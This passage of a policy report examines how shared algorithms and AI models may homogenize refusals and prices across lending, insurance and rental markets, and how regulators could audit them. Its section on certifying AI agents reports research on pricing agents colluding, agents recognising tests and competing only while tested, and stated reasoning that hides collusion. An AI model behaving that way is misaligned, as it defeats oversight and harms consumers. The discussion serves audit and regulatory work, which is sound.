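No published study appears to have followed mortgage applicants or prospective tenants from firm to firm and counted how many were refused everywhere. The closest evidence is about borrowers who keep searching. In *Searching for Approval* (2024), the economist Sumit Agarwal and his co-authors combined credit-check records with mortgage data. Borrowers who searched a lot paid higher interest rates than those who searched less, which would be surprising if they were searching only for a better deal. The economists argue that many of them were still looking because lenders had turned them down. The result suggests that refusals tend to fall on the same people, but the interest-rate data cover only people who eventually got a loan.

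Researchers lack the data they need to measure systemic rejection. The CFPB explains that the public version of the federal mortgage records omits the underwriting systems' results. Bhutta and colleagues had those results but did not link applications that the same person made to several lenders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published VantageScore and FICO 10T scores for loans they bought between 2013 and 2025. Researchers can use these scores to compare the models on people who got loans, but not on people whom lenders refused. Landlords have no general duty to report refusals.

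Lenders that often override a shared system can still refuse the same applicants more often than they would if they decided independently. Suppose three lenders use an underwriting system that recommends refusing 12% of applicants. Each lender independently refuses half of these people and 5% of everyone else, or 10.4% of all applicants. If the three lenders' decisions were unrelated, about 0.11% of applicants would be refused by all three. With the shared system, the figure is about 1.5%, or 13 times as many. As in the earlier example of strong and weak borrowers, real differences in risk would account for part of this excess.

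### When many lenders tighten at once

Shared models could also change how access varies over time. Suppose a recession leads the five lenders in the earlier example to raise their refusal rates from 20% to 35%. The share of applicants refused by all five would rise from 0.03% to about 0.5% if they decided independently, and from 20% to 35% if they shared a model. Results for real lenders would fall between these extremes.

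Steven Laufer and Andrew Paciorek, in *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability*, found that lenders simultaneously tightened credit after the financial crisis by introducing progressively higher minimum credit scores. People below the new minimums borrowed far less than they otherwise would have, and the effect was still sizeable up to four years later. If other lenders had readily accepted these people, the effect should have been small and brief. This is probably the best field evidence that similar rules at many lenders can close off most of a market, although the study did not track individual refusals.

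Machine learning did not cause that episode. Bhutta and colleagues explain that lenders use overlays partly because they fear having to take back loans that go bad. Lenders also tightened their standards when the pandemic began. In April 2020, JPMorgan Chase started requiring a credit score of at least 700 and a 20% deposit for most new home loans. Managers made these decisions because they feared losses, and they used credit scores as a simple way to carry them out.

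A software update can lead lenders across the country to loosen or tighten their standards at the same time, without a crisis and without each lender deciding to do so. In July 2017 Fannie Mae changed its Desktop Underwriter software to accept more borrowers whose debt payments took between 45% and 50% of their income. Such loans soon became much more common, and in March 2018 Fannie Mae made the software stricter again.

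Financial regulators are mainly worried about what newer models might do. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that a weakness in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and so misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers. The warning was about a possible future problem, not an observed cut in credit. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, had listed correlated behaviour among AI's risks in November 2024. In an October 2025 report on how authorities could monitor the use of AI, the board found that many still lacked the data to do so.

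In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms used AI, and outside suppliers provided the AI for a third of all uses. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The figures show that firms have some suppliers in common, but because they cover the whole financial sector, they don't show that lenders' credit models would fail together.

### Changes to US fair-lending rules

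Until 2026, a federal rule on credit discrimination covered some harm that lenders did not intend. Under disparate impact, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without good reason. Suppose a minimum credit score of 640 excludes 30% of one racial group and 10% of another. The lender would have to show that the minimum served a legitimate business need. It could still lose if another policy, such as considering rent payments, met the same need with less harm.

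The CFPB has removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the act.

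By spring 2026 the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender that applies a common score to everyone will rarely leave such evidence.

Housing law has changed less. In January, the federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulations. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that this would leave the standards to the courts. Disparate-impact claims would remain available because, as the National Council of State Housing Agencies (NCSHA) notes, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The act covers rentals and mortgages, so renters could still bring a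 case like the one against SafeRent, and mortgage applicants could still challenge a lender's cut-off. They would get less help from federal agencies. National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, a guide for landlords, reports that HUD now prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination.

The changes matter most for credit cards, car loans and other lending outside housing. More of these lenders now count as individually compliant under federal regulations, although their models may be the same as before. They also have less reason to look for alternatives to a standard score. This could plausibly make their decisions more alike, but the rule is new and there has been little time to observe its effects.

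Even the old test examined one firm's policy at a time, so it could have missed a market-wide gap like the one in Gradwohl and colleagues' example of two fair lenders.

States can still enforce their own laws against lenders that federal regulators don't pursue. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its underwriting, without admitting wrongdoing. The state's attorney general alleged that one of Earnest's models had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

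## Evidence from insurance

Insurers have lawfully pooled their claims records for generations while competing for the same customers. State regulators also review insurers' pricing formulas, which they almost never do for market rents. Insurance therefore shows what competitors can share without fixing prices and how much regulators can learn from pricing formulas.

### Shared losses, separate prices

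Suppose a small insurer covers 2,000 homes, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a serious fire in any year. It expects ten fires but could easily have seven one year and thirteen the next, so its own records are a poor guide to the risk. Insurers that pool their records on 200,000 homes can expect 1,000 fires a year and will usually see between 970 and 1,030. Pooling records helps small insurers and newcomers most, because large insurers already have plenty of their own.

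Rating organisations collect these records from competing insurers. The best known in US home insurance is ISO, part of the data company Verisk. It publishes loss costs, which are estimates of what insurers will pay to settle and handle claims for each unit of cover. Each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit. If the loss cost is $700, an insurer that needs 30% of the premium for expenses and profit charges $1,000, and one that needs 35% charges $1,077.

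Until about 1990, ISO recommended complete rates that included expenses and profit. It then switched to loss costs and left each insurer to set its own markup. RealPage's software, by contrast, allegedly used competitors' private leases to recommend the final rent, markup included. The closest rental equivalent to a loss cost would be a pooled estimate of repair bills.

Insurers also have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law that landlords lack. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that this law applied to insurance, in a case against nearly 200 fire insurers accused of fixing rates through a regional association. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts the business of insurance to the extent that states regulate it. The exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation, so insurers that agreed to refuse a group of customers could still face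 a federal case.

### What rate filings reveal

Some states require a home insurer to file its rating plan and get approval before using it, while others let the insurer use the plan as soon as it is filed and may object later. States usually require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

Regulators can find practices in these plans that customers would never notice. Some insurers had begun charging more to people who seemed unlikely to shop around, a practice called price optimisation. Maryland restricted it in 2014, and California, Ohio and other states soon followed. RealPage filed no such plan, so the public learned about its alleged floor and ceiling on rents from a lawsuit.

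Filing also slows price changes. An insurer that waits weeks or months for a new rate cannot respond to a rival's price cut within minutes, unlike the software in Brown and MacKay's models. However, public filings let insurers study each other's formulas, which makes secret price cuts almost impossible and could help insurers coordinate.

The main weakness is that regulators assess each filing separately. They ask whether one insurer's rates fit its expected costs. If ten insurers rely on the same flawed model, that model will support all ten filings. Vendors can also be slow to explain their products. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has described one vendor that withheld information, then provided it soon after regulators drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using that vendor. NAIC says such problems are most evident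 in rate filings for property and casualty insurance, which includes home insurance.

### How a catastrophe model prices a house

Past claims don't predict rare disasters well, because a canyon that has not burned for 40 years may burn next summer. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible years of fires, floods or storms. For each simulated event, the model estimates how severe it would be at a particular house, how much it would damage a building of that type, and how much of the damage the policy would cover.

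Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years for a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild. Fire reaches the house in 60 of those years and destroys two thirds of its value on average. The losses add up to $20 million, or $2,000 per simulated year. This average annual loss is the starting point for the premium.

An insurer with 400 such houses in one canyon expects to pay $800,000 a year on average, but a single fire that reached all of them would cost about $133 million. To cover that loss, it must hold capital or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If reinsurance costs $800 per house, the insurer needs at least $2,800 from each customer before its own expenses. It will probably refuse to insure a house there if the state allows it to charge only $2,000. Even at a higher premium, it may refuse if it already covers too many houses nearby.

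Many insurers also use simpler wildfire scores, based on vegetation, slope and access for fire engines, and decline to cover houses that score above a cut-off. An error in the vegetation data can lead to a refusal, much like an error in the shared credit file. Since 2022, California has required insurers to tell homeowners their wildfire score and let them appeal it.

### Few vendors, but not one opinion

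A few companies supply most of the catastrophe models that US insurers use. The main ones are Verisk, Moody's, Cotality (formerly CoreLogic) and Karen Clark & Company. Moody's entered the business in 2021 by buying RMS, one of the oldest modelling firms.

With so few vendors, a revision to one model can affect many insurers at once. In 2011 RMS released a new US hurricane model that sharply raised estimated losses for many insurers, especially away from the coast. The revision drew on better data about inland wind damage, so the higher estimates may have been right, but the actual danger from hurricanes had not suddenly changed.

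Models can disagree widely about individual properties. *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders, 2024) compared national flood data from First Street, a climate-risk data provider, with a detailed model of Los Angeles that included its drains. The two had only about a one in four chance of agreeing on which properties were at risk. The detailed model was a research model and the comparison did not cover insurers' decisions, so it does not show how often two insurers would refuse the same house.

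Wildfire pricing also varies widely among California insurers. In *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (2024), Judson Boomhower and three other economists compared insurers' filed prices with detailed data on each property's fire risk. They found that insurers with cruder measures of that risk charged more in dangerous areas or stayed out of them.

The economists explain this as a winner's curse, like the one lenders face in Broecker's model. An insurer with a crude score tends to attract the houses that better-informed rivals have priced higher. Differences between models can therefore reduce the supply of cover, and giving every insurer the better model might bring some insurers back into the market.

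### Non-renewals and insurers of last resort

In California, insurers declined to renew about 235,000 home policies in 2019, 31% more than in 2018, according to the state's insurance department. The increase was 61% in areas with moderate to very high fire risk. Nationally, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office found that between 2018 and 2022, non-renewal rates were about 80% higher and premiums 82% higher in the riskiest fifth of ZIP codes than in the safest fifth.

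These figures do not show how many households found another insurer. Enrolment in an insurer of last resort comes closer to measuring systemic rejection, because these plans are meant for people who cannot get ordinary cover. California's is the FAIR Plan, which the state's property insurers jointly fund. It reports that the value of the property it covered rose from $458 billion in September 2024 to $696 billion a year later. Higher rebuilding costs explain part of the increase, and some customers may have had an offer elsewhere that they could not afford.

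The FAIR Plan can also give insurers a reason to withdraw when another insurer does. When the plan takes on risky houses that one company has dropped, the remaining companies share the potential bill. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the plan demanded $1 billion from its member insurers.

Standard US home policies exclude floods, and most people who want flood cover buy it from a federal programme. Since 2021 the programme has used catastrophe models, including commercial ones, to set premiums for individual buildings. It cannot turn away an eligible building in a participating community for being too risky, so a bad score leads to a higher premium instead of a refusal.

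### Why insurers withdrew

Insurers may leave the same places because their models are similar, but also because those places are dangerous. The actuarial firm Milliman estimated that California's fires of 2017 and 2018 cost home insurers about twice the underwriting profit they had made in the state since 1991. After such losses, insurers would have reconsidered covering homes there even if they had no software in common.

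Reinsurance also became more expensive. *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk* (Benjamin Keys and Philip Mulder, 2024) used mortgage payment records to estimate that the average home insurance premium rose by 33% between 2020 and 2023. Premiums also became more closely tied to local disaster risk, largely because insurers passed on reinsurance costs. This does not entirely rule out an effect of shared models, since reinsurers use many of the same model vendors as insurers.

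When regulation stops insurers from raising prices to cover higher costs, they may refuse coverage instead. California used to make insurers base the catastrophe part of their rates on average losses over at least 20 years, and did not let them pass most reinsurance costs on to customers. Under these rules, non-renewals rose years before insurers could use catastrophe models to set wildfire rates, so modelled rates cannot explain that rise. Wildfire scores may still have influenced which houses insurers dropped.

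At the end of 2024, California changed its rules to let insurers use catastrophe models for wildfire and include reinsurance costs in their rates. In return, insurers must commit to covering more homes in distressed areas, with a general target of 85% of their statewide market share. An insurer with 10% of the state's market would aim to cover 8.5% of homes in those areas. Some insurers can instead promise a smaller increase, which consumer advocates have criticised as a loophole. In 2025 the state completed reviews of wildfire models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. Catching an error in one of these models protects the customers of every insurer that uses it, but an error the reviewers miss could enter many rate filings.

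Florida's experience suggests that models alone do not determine whether insurers stay in a market. The state has reviewed hurricane models since the 1990s. Citizens, its insurer of last resort, grew to about 1.4 million policies in 2023, then fell below 1 million by the end of 2024, after the state restricted lawsuits over claims and private insurers took over many policies. Insurers relied on catastrophe models during both the growth and the decline. No study appears to have isolated how much shared models contribute to insurers' withdrawals.

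### The MultiPlan case

Doctors and hospitals accuse health insurers of using software from one company, MultiPlan (now called Claritev), to hold down payments for care. Because the insurers are buyers in this market, the alleged harm is that prices are too low.

The dispute concerns out-of-network care, for which the insurer and the doctor have not agreed a price in advance. Insurers once based payments on what doctors in the area typically charged. They usually offered 80% to 90% of that amount, according to *Case Management Order No. 14* (2025), federal judge Matthew Kennelly's ruling on whether the case could proceed. MultiPlan's Data iSight program instead uses the estimated cost of the service and the median payment for similar ones, and tends to produce lower figures. More than 700 insurers and other payers had contracts with MultiPlan, which handled over 80% of out-of-network payments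 in 2019.

Before MultiPlan, most insurers used a shared database run by Ingenix, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, for about a decade. UnitedHealth had created it by combining two databases of medical charges that it bought in 1998. After an investigation by New York's attorney general, UnitedHealth agreed in 2009 to close Ingenix and pay $50 million towards an independent replacement. Insurers began moving to MultiPlan as their obligations to use the replacement expired.

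MultiPlan's fee depends on the gap between the doctor's bill and the insurer's payment, according to HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*. If the fee were 10% of that gap, MultiPlan would earn $50 on a $1,000 bill when the insurer pays $500, and $60 when it pays $400. Harrington's zero-markup result does not cover fees of this kind.

If only one insurer pays doctors too little, they may refuse its patients, who may then change insurers. The industry calls this "abrasion". If every large insurer pays less, doctors have few better-paying patients to choose instead. Kennelly found it plausible that insurers would have hesitated to adopt MultiPlan's low rates unless they expected others to do the same.

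In June 2025 the judge allowed the antitrust claims to proceed under a hub-and-spoke theory. He rejected the argument that MultiPlan competed with the insurers, and held that its separate contracts with them were not direct evidence of an agreement among the insurers. Insurers could set their own limits in the program, but he reasoned that an agreement to pay within a low range would still be price fixing. A California state court had ruled the other way on a similar claim in 2024, holding that out-of-network care had no separate price that insurers could fix.

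MultiPlan says its rates are only recommendations and denies that its services are a conspiracy. The defendants also argue that doctors can bill patients for whatever the insurer does not pay, and that lower payments reduce patients' costs. But according to the complaints, doctors who accept a MultiPlan offer must give up the right to bill the patient, and doctors accept over 95% of first offers. Kennelly held that lower costs cannot excuse price fixing. Lower payments may reduce households' premiums, but they may also leave fewer doctors willing to treat them.

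The latest rulings also favoured the doctors. On 24 June 2026 Kennelly refused to let the defendants argue that doctors' own improper billing should defeat their claims, according to *MultiPlan Litigation Update June 2026* (2026) from the Colorado Medical Society, one of the plaintiffs. Two days later he allowed some plaintiffs to add more defendants, and HFMA puts the number of eligible insurers at 17. The first trials should begin in early 2028. The plaintiffs estimate their losses at more than $100 billion, but no court has decided whether insurers conspired or how far payments fell.

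A newer complaint alleges that the effects reached insurers that never used MultiPlan (Romero, 2026, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*). This would match Harrington's model, in which landlords without the software also raise rents. A similar case in Massachusetts concerns the vendor Zelis, which says that its tools use public data. One defendant, Elevance Health, filed its response in August (*Answer to Plaintiffs' Second Amended and Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

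Reviews of premiums would probably not have revealed the alleged scheme, because lower payments to doctors appear in a rate filing as lower costs. The antitrust exemption for insurance gives the defendants little protection. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that an insurer's price agreements with pharmacies were not part of the business of insurance, and in 2021 Congress removed most of the exemption for health insurers.

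### What supervisors ask about AI

US state regulators are developing a common set of questions about insurers' AI. An early version, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, has four optional parts that cover how much AI a company uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk models and the data behind them. Twelve states began testing the questions in March 2026, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). Regulators planned to consider a final version at their autumn meeting, PYMNTS reported in *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

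After the trial, regulators added requests for a list of each company's models and an explanation of how the company oversees models from vendors, according to a summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The answers would help a regulator find a badly supervised model at one insurer, but someone would have to compare insurers' lists to find out whether companies across the market depend on the same models or vendors.

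Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, warned the regulators in August that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a vendor, while a single weakness could affect many insurers at once. He also said that AI agents were mostly in early trials, and that insurers typically told him they did not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitored it if they did. His impressions came mainly from conversations, and insurers' answers may depend on whether they count older statistical models as AI.

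European guidance has a similar focus. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The high-risk category includes pricing and risk assessment for individuals in life and health insurance but not in home insurance, so the opinion covers home insurance. Under the opinion, insurers should have good data, records, explanations and human oversight in proportion to the risk, and they are responsible for systems they buy. A separate EU law on digital resilience does address a risk across firms, the possible failure of technology suppliers on which the financial sector depends. It provides for identifying those suppliers, but not for measuring whether insurers refuse the same people.

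Capital rules could make insurers more alike. In spring 2026, US regulators considered a wildfire proposal for the formula that determines how much capital insurers need, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. If insurers calculate that capital with the same few models, an overestimate of wildfire risk in one area would make that area more expensive for all of them to cover.

The US proposal that comes closest to giving regulators a market-wide view is a register of the vendors that supply insurers with data and models. A December 2025 draft would have required vendors to register with states before insurers used their products (Foley & Lardner, *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*). Critics objected to the cost and questioned whether states had authority over vendors (Foley & Lardner, *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*). The July 2026 draft made registration voluntary and limited it to pricing and underwriting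 in property and casualty insurance, but the register would still record which insurers had bought each vendor's data or models (NAIC, 2026).

California's insurance department is asking insurers how they use AI and what role vendors play, with answers due on 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The answers could show which insurers share a vendor, but two insurers with the same wildfire model may still set different cut-offs for refusing to insure a house.

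## How market-wide effects could be monitored

To find out whether software is raising prices or shutting people out across a market, a regulator needs to know which firms use which vendor or model, how their prices respond to rivals' prices, and which people every firm refuses. No single firm's records contain all this information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, reaches the same conclusion about herding and collusion, and notes that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market.

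### Who holds the records

| What a regulator needs to see | Useful records | Who holds them | Who could demand them in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vendors and models | Client lists, model versions, dates of adoption | Vendors and their clients | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, insurance regulators |
| Responses to rivals' prices | Recommended and final prices, overrides, the rival prices each program received | Vendors, landlords, insurers | Justice Department, FTC, state attorneys general, insurance regulators |
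| Refusals by every firm | Applications and decisions, with a code for each person | Lenders, insurers, landlords and screening companies | CFPB for lenders and credit bureaus, insurance regulators for insurers |

The Justice Department can demand documents for an antitrust investigation. The FTC can order companies other than banks to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. The CFPB can order reports from lenders and their service providers to monitor a market, but it seems unlikely to use this power to count refusals because it has stopped looking for disparate impact. No federal agency routinely collects landlords' decisions on applicants, so a state or city that wanted this data would probably have to pass a law.

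A list of vendors could also make two lenders with nearly the same model look unrelated. The Financial Stability Board found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that when firms buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. A regulator would have to ask about the original model, its version and its data sources as well as the supplier's name.

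### An access monitor for four lenders

Suppose that 10,000 people each apply to the same four lenders. Each lender refuses 30% of them, and 900 people are refused by all four. If the lenders' decisions were independent, we would expect all four to refuse only 81 people (0.3⁴ of the applicants). The actual number is about 11 times as high, which looks like strong evidence that the lenders share a model.

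Now suppose that an investigator divides the applicants by risk:

| Group | People | Refusal rate at each lender | Expected refusals by all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 80% | 819 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 17.5% | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 30% | 827 |

The ratio falls from 11 to 1.09. As in the earlier example of strong and weak credit, differences in risk caused nearly all the apparent excess. The remaining 73 refusals are probably not due to chance, since random variation would typically move the total by only about 22, but they could easily come from differences in risk within the two groups.

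The choice of baseline can therefore affect the ratio more than anything the lenders do. A monitor that used only the simple baseline would report outcome homogenization in almost every credit market. It would be better to publish the ratio under several baselines, along with the number of people every lender refused.

Adjusting for risk can also hide a shared error if the error is in the risk score itself. Suppose all four lenders rely on one credit score, and the investigator uses the same score to form the groups. Half of the 2,000 people in the high-risk group are there only because of mistakes in their credit files, and would repay as reliably as everyone else. Their refusals look expected in the table, so the investigator finds almost nothing wrong.

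With accurate information, the investigator would put 1,000 people in the high-risk group and 9,000 in the other group, which would have an average refusal rate of 24.4%. The baseline would then be about 442 people refused by all four lenders, and the ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.09.

An investigator can reduce this danger by measuring risk with information the shared score does not use, such as rent payments or bank records. Later repayment would be a better measure, but lenders would have to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off to observe it. Investigators could also use corrected credit files to identify refusals with a common cause, such as when four lenders refuse someone and all four reverse their decisions after a bureau deletes a false debt.

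Real applicants apply to different lenders, and most stop after an approval, so those who reach a fourth lender are mostly people the first three refused. In their hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues could follow people between employers because pymetrics gave each applicant a single code, and more than 500,000 of them had applied more than once. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics also barred the company from editing or vetoing their work, and a lending monitor would need similar terms.

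A regulator could send the same set of anonymous applicant files to every lender's software, as researchers studying hiring ran the same applicants through hundreds of models. The regulator would not need to track individuals, and differences in who applies to which lender would not affect the results. However, the test leaves out cases where employees override the software, so it measures agreement between programs rather than actual exclusion.

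### Signs of coordination in price data

Advertised rents are the easiest evidence on prices to collect. An analyst could look for rents that move together, price wars that follow a cut, or rents that change after private news, such as the burst pipe in the earlier example. However, advertisements may omit discounts, and a new employer in town can raise every rent at once.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that honest bidders in an online auction market moved together so much that a correlation test would need a very high threshold to avoid false alarms. They suggest counting independent decision-makers instead. Correlation tests also miss landlords who hold a high joint rent steady. In the earlier two-landlord example, rents that stay at 50 move no more closely together than rents that stay at 33.3.

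A conduct test, which compares the costs implied by independent and joint pricing, can detect a steady overcharge. It raises a false alarm if costs are higher where users of the same program are neighbours, or if the model misestimates competition between nearly full buildings. It can miss a markup that is small or lasts only a year or two. It is also slow; the 2026 study by Calder-Wang and Kim covers rents only up to 2019. The test is therefore more useful for deciding whether a past practice did harm than for stopping a current one.

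### Auditing a seller's price records

An auditor with access to a firm's records can check whether its prices made sense for a seller acting alone. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test based on "calibrated regret". For each price a seller used, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on those occasions, with rivals' prices unchanged. This regret is low for a seller that competes well and higher for a seller in a cartel, which could have gained by undercutting the other members.

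The two-landlord example shows how sensitive the test is:

| Rent both landlords charge | Best rent if the other landlord's stays the same | Profit gained by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 0% |
| 33.8 | 33.45 | 0.01% |
| 40 | 35 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 37.5 | 12.5% |

The test easily detects the full joint rent, but regret shrinks with the square of the overcharge. At a rent of 40, tenants pay 20% above the competitive level, and each landlord's regret is only about 2% of profit. The rent of 33.8 is 1.4% above the competitive level, the same percentage that Calder-Wang and Kim attributed to coordination in 2019. An overcharge of that size would be almost impossible to detect in this example.

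The auditor also needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. Hartline, Long and Zhang solve this by having the program choose prices partly at random and record each price it charges, the resulting sales and the probability of every price it might have chosen. If the program charges 37.5 in a random tenth of months, the auditor can use those months to see how many tenants the lower rent attracts.

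The original test required a seller to have some chance of charging every possible price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement because a seller may have good reasons to avoid certain prices. Where data are missing, the new test uses the highest regret consistent with the records, so a seller cannot pass by hiding information.

Some high prices pass the audit when the regulator is uncertain about costs. Neither landlord in the example has any costs, but a landlord with a cost of 25 per flat would do best to charge 50 when the other charges 50. If the regulator cannot rule out a cost of 25, both landlords pass at the full joint rent. If it can rule out costs above 10, they pass only at rents up to about 40. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same weakness with simulated Q-learning sellers, which failed when the auditor considered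 a narrow range of possible costs and passed when the range was wide. They suggest investigating costs in each market and say vendors could log the costs their clients enter.

False alarms come from sellers who don't maximise profit. Suppose one landlord charges 25 out of concern for tenants while the other charges 33.3. The generous landlord could earn 6.7% more, so its regret is three times that of each landlord in the pair charging 40. Hartline and colleagues accept that such sellers would fail, but argue that a profit-seeking firm has no good business reason to use a program that prices badly. This argument is less convincing for a non-profit landlord. A regulator could avoid most of these false alarms by failing only sellers that would have earned more by charging less.

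The test also needs a great deal of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for a test that passes sellers with regret up to a chosen limit and fails those with more than twice that limit. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number of pricing rounds is

(number of possible prices × highest price / (lowest probability of any price × regret limit))²

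With ten possible prices, at least a 1% chance of each and a limit of 5% of the highest price, the formula requires 400 million rounds. That number guarantees accuracy even in the worst case, so a practical test might need far fewer. But a landlord who changes rents daily produces only 365 rounds a year. Hartline and colleagues recommend the method mainly for online markets with many transactions.

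Requiring sellers to pass such an audit would probably take new legislation, because the audit would cover high prices that firms reach without an agreement.

### Testing programs in a sandbox

A regulator could also study how a program reacts in a sandbox, an artificial market separate from real customers. Reading the source code can show which data a program uses, as it did in the Yardi case in California, but it cannot replace sandbox tests. Hartline and colleagues point out that a neural network's code reveals little about how the network will behave.

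Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose testing fixed copies of the sellers' programs to find what they would charge after every possible combination of recent prices. The auditor draws each combination as a point, with an arrow to the combination that would follow. With two sellers and three possible prices, there are nine points. In a competitive example, all nine lead directly to the pair of low prices. In a collusive example, seven of the nine lead first to the pair of low prices, which is the punishment, and then back to a higher pair.

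A bottleneck, meaning a point through which most return routes pass, is a warning sign. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, the strength of the bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with the sellers' profit index. An auditor can calculate this strength without data on costs or demand. But with a correlation of that size, an auditor would misjudge many individual cases, and there is no established threshold for failing a program. A bottleneck may also appear because a program reacts arbitrarily to prices it rarely met in training.

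The method cannot detect collusion in which sellers punish a price cut by charging low prices forever, because the high price no longer appears at the end of the main routes. It also requires testing a program against the rival it learned against. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had learned against different opponents, the average profit index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. A regulator that tested one landlord's program against a substitute rival could therefore conclude that it was harmless, even if it kept rents high when competing with the neighboring landlord's program.

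Pricing programs are even harder to test in large markets. If two programs each choose from 15 prices and remember one period, an auditor has 225 combinations of past prices to test. With five programs that remember two periods, there are about 577 billion. The auditor could test a sample, but might miss the combinations that trigger a punishment.

The sandbox must also reproduce the program's actual inputs. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on the information the programs use. For language models, Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover the model, its instructions and how the firm sets it up, including how often the model sets prices and what record of past prices it receives.

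The result of a trial can also depend on its length. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, simple learning programs with limited feedback needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle at competitive prices. A shorter trial could fail a program that would eventually compete, although a program used by a real landlord might take centuries to reach that point.

### Certifying agents before use

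*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect markets. The tests would be secret and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Each agent would face copies of itself and a range of other sellers, some competitive and some collusive. Changing the agent's instructions or retraining it would void the certificate.

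The proposal requires examiners to look at prices as well as profits, because low profits don't always mean low prices. In its experiments, researchers told a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion and gave it a definition of a cartel. The model's profit index fell almost to zero, which would normally suggest strong competition, but its average price was $2.07, above the monopoly price of $1.93.

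An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and compete only during the test. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which controlled their emissions properly only during official tests, and suggests measuring the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) concludes that agents' stated reasons are not enough to show whether they are colluding.

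Firms could also undo a certified fix. By adjusting the DeepSeek model's internal activity, the researchers could move its profit index from about 0.01 to 0.78. Developers can use this method to make a model compete, but it can also make the model collude. An inspector would need to check that the agent in use was the one that had passed.

A narrow certificate might cover one product, region and price range, while a broad one would cover a model for many uses. Narrow certificates should miss fewer problems, but firms would need many of them, which would cost more than one broad certificate. The tests for either kind could unfairly fail an agent that keeps prices high only when competing with copies of itself, if its actual competitors would be human sellers who undercut it.

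Critics object that certification would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a rival's prices. The paper replies that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain without communicating, and agents do not. This is a reasonable argument for testing agents, but it relies heavily on results from small artificial markets. Results from rental markets with many buildings and limited stock would make a much stronger case for licensing.

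### What existing instruments can see

Federal mortgage disclosures are the best starting point for monitoring access to credit across the market. They cover refused applications as well as loans, and the public version names the lender, the underwriting system and the type of credit score. It omits the score itself and the system's recommendation, and has no identifier linking a person's applications to different lenders. Regulators also have application dates and property addresses, so they could probably link many of the applications that people made to several lenders for the same house. They would lose track of buyers who gave up on that house and tried for another.

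Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could fill part of this gap because their systems may receive the same borrower's file from several lenders. Their records include the systems' recommendations, and the mortgage disclosures include lenders' final decisions. A regulator that combined the two could distinguish refusals that followed a shared recommendation from those that lenders made on their own.

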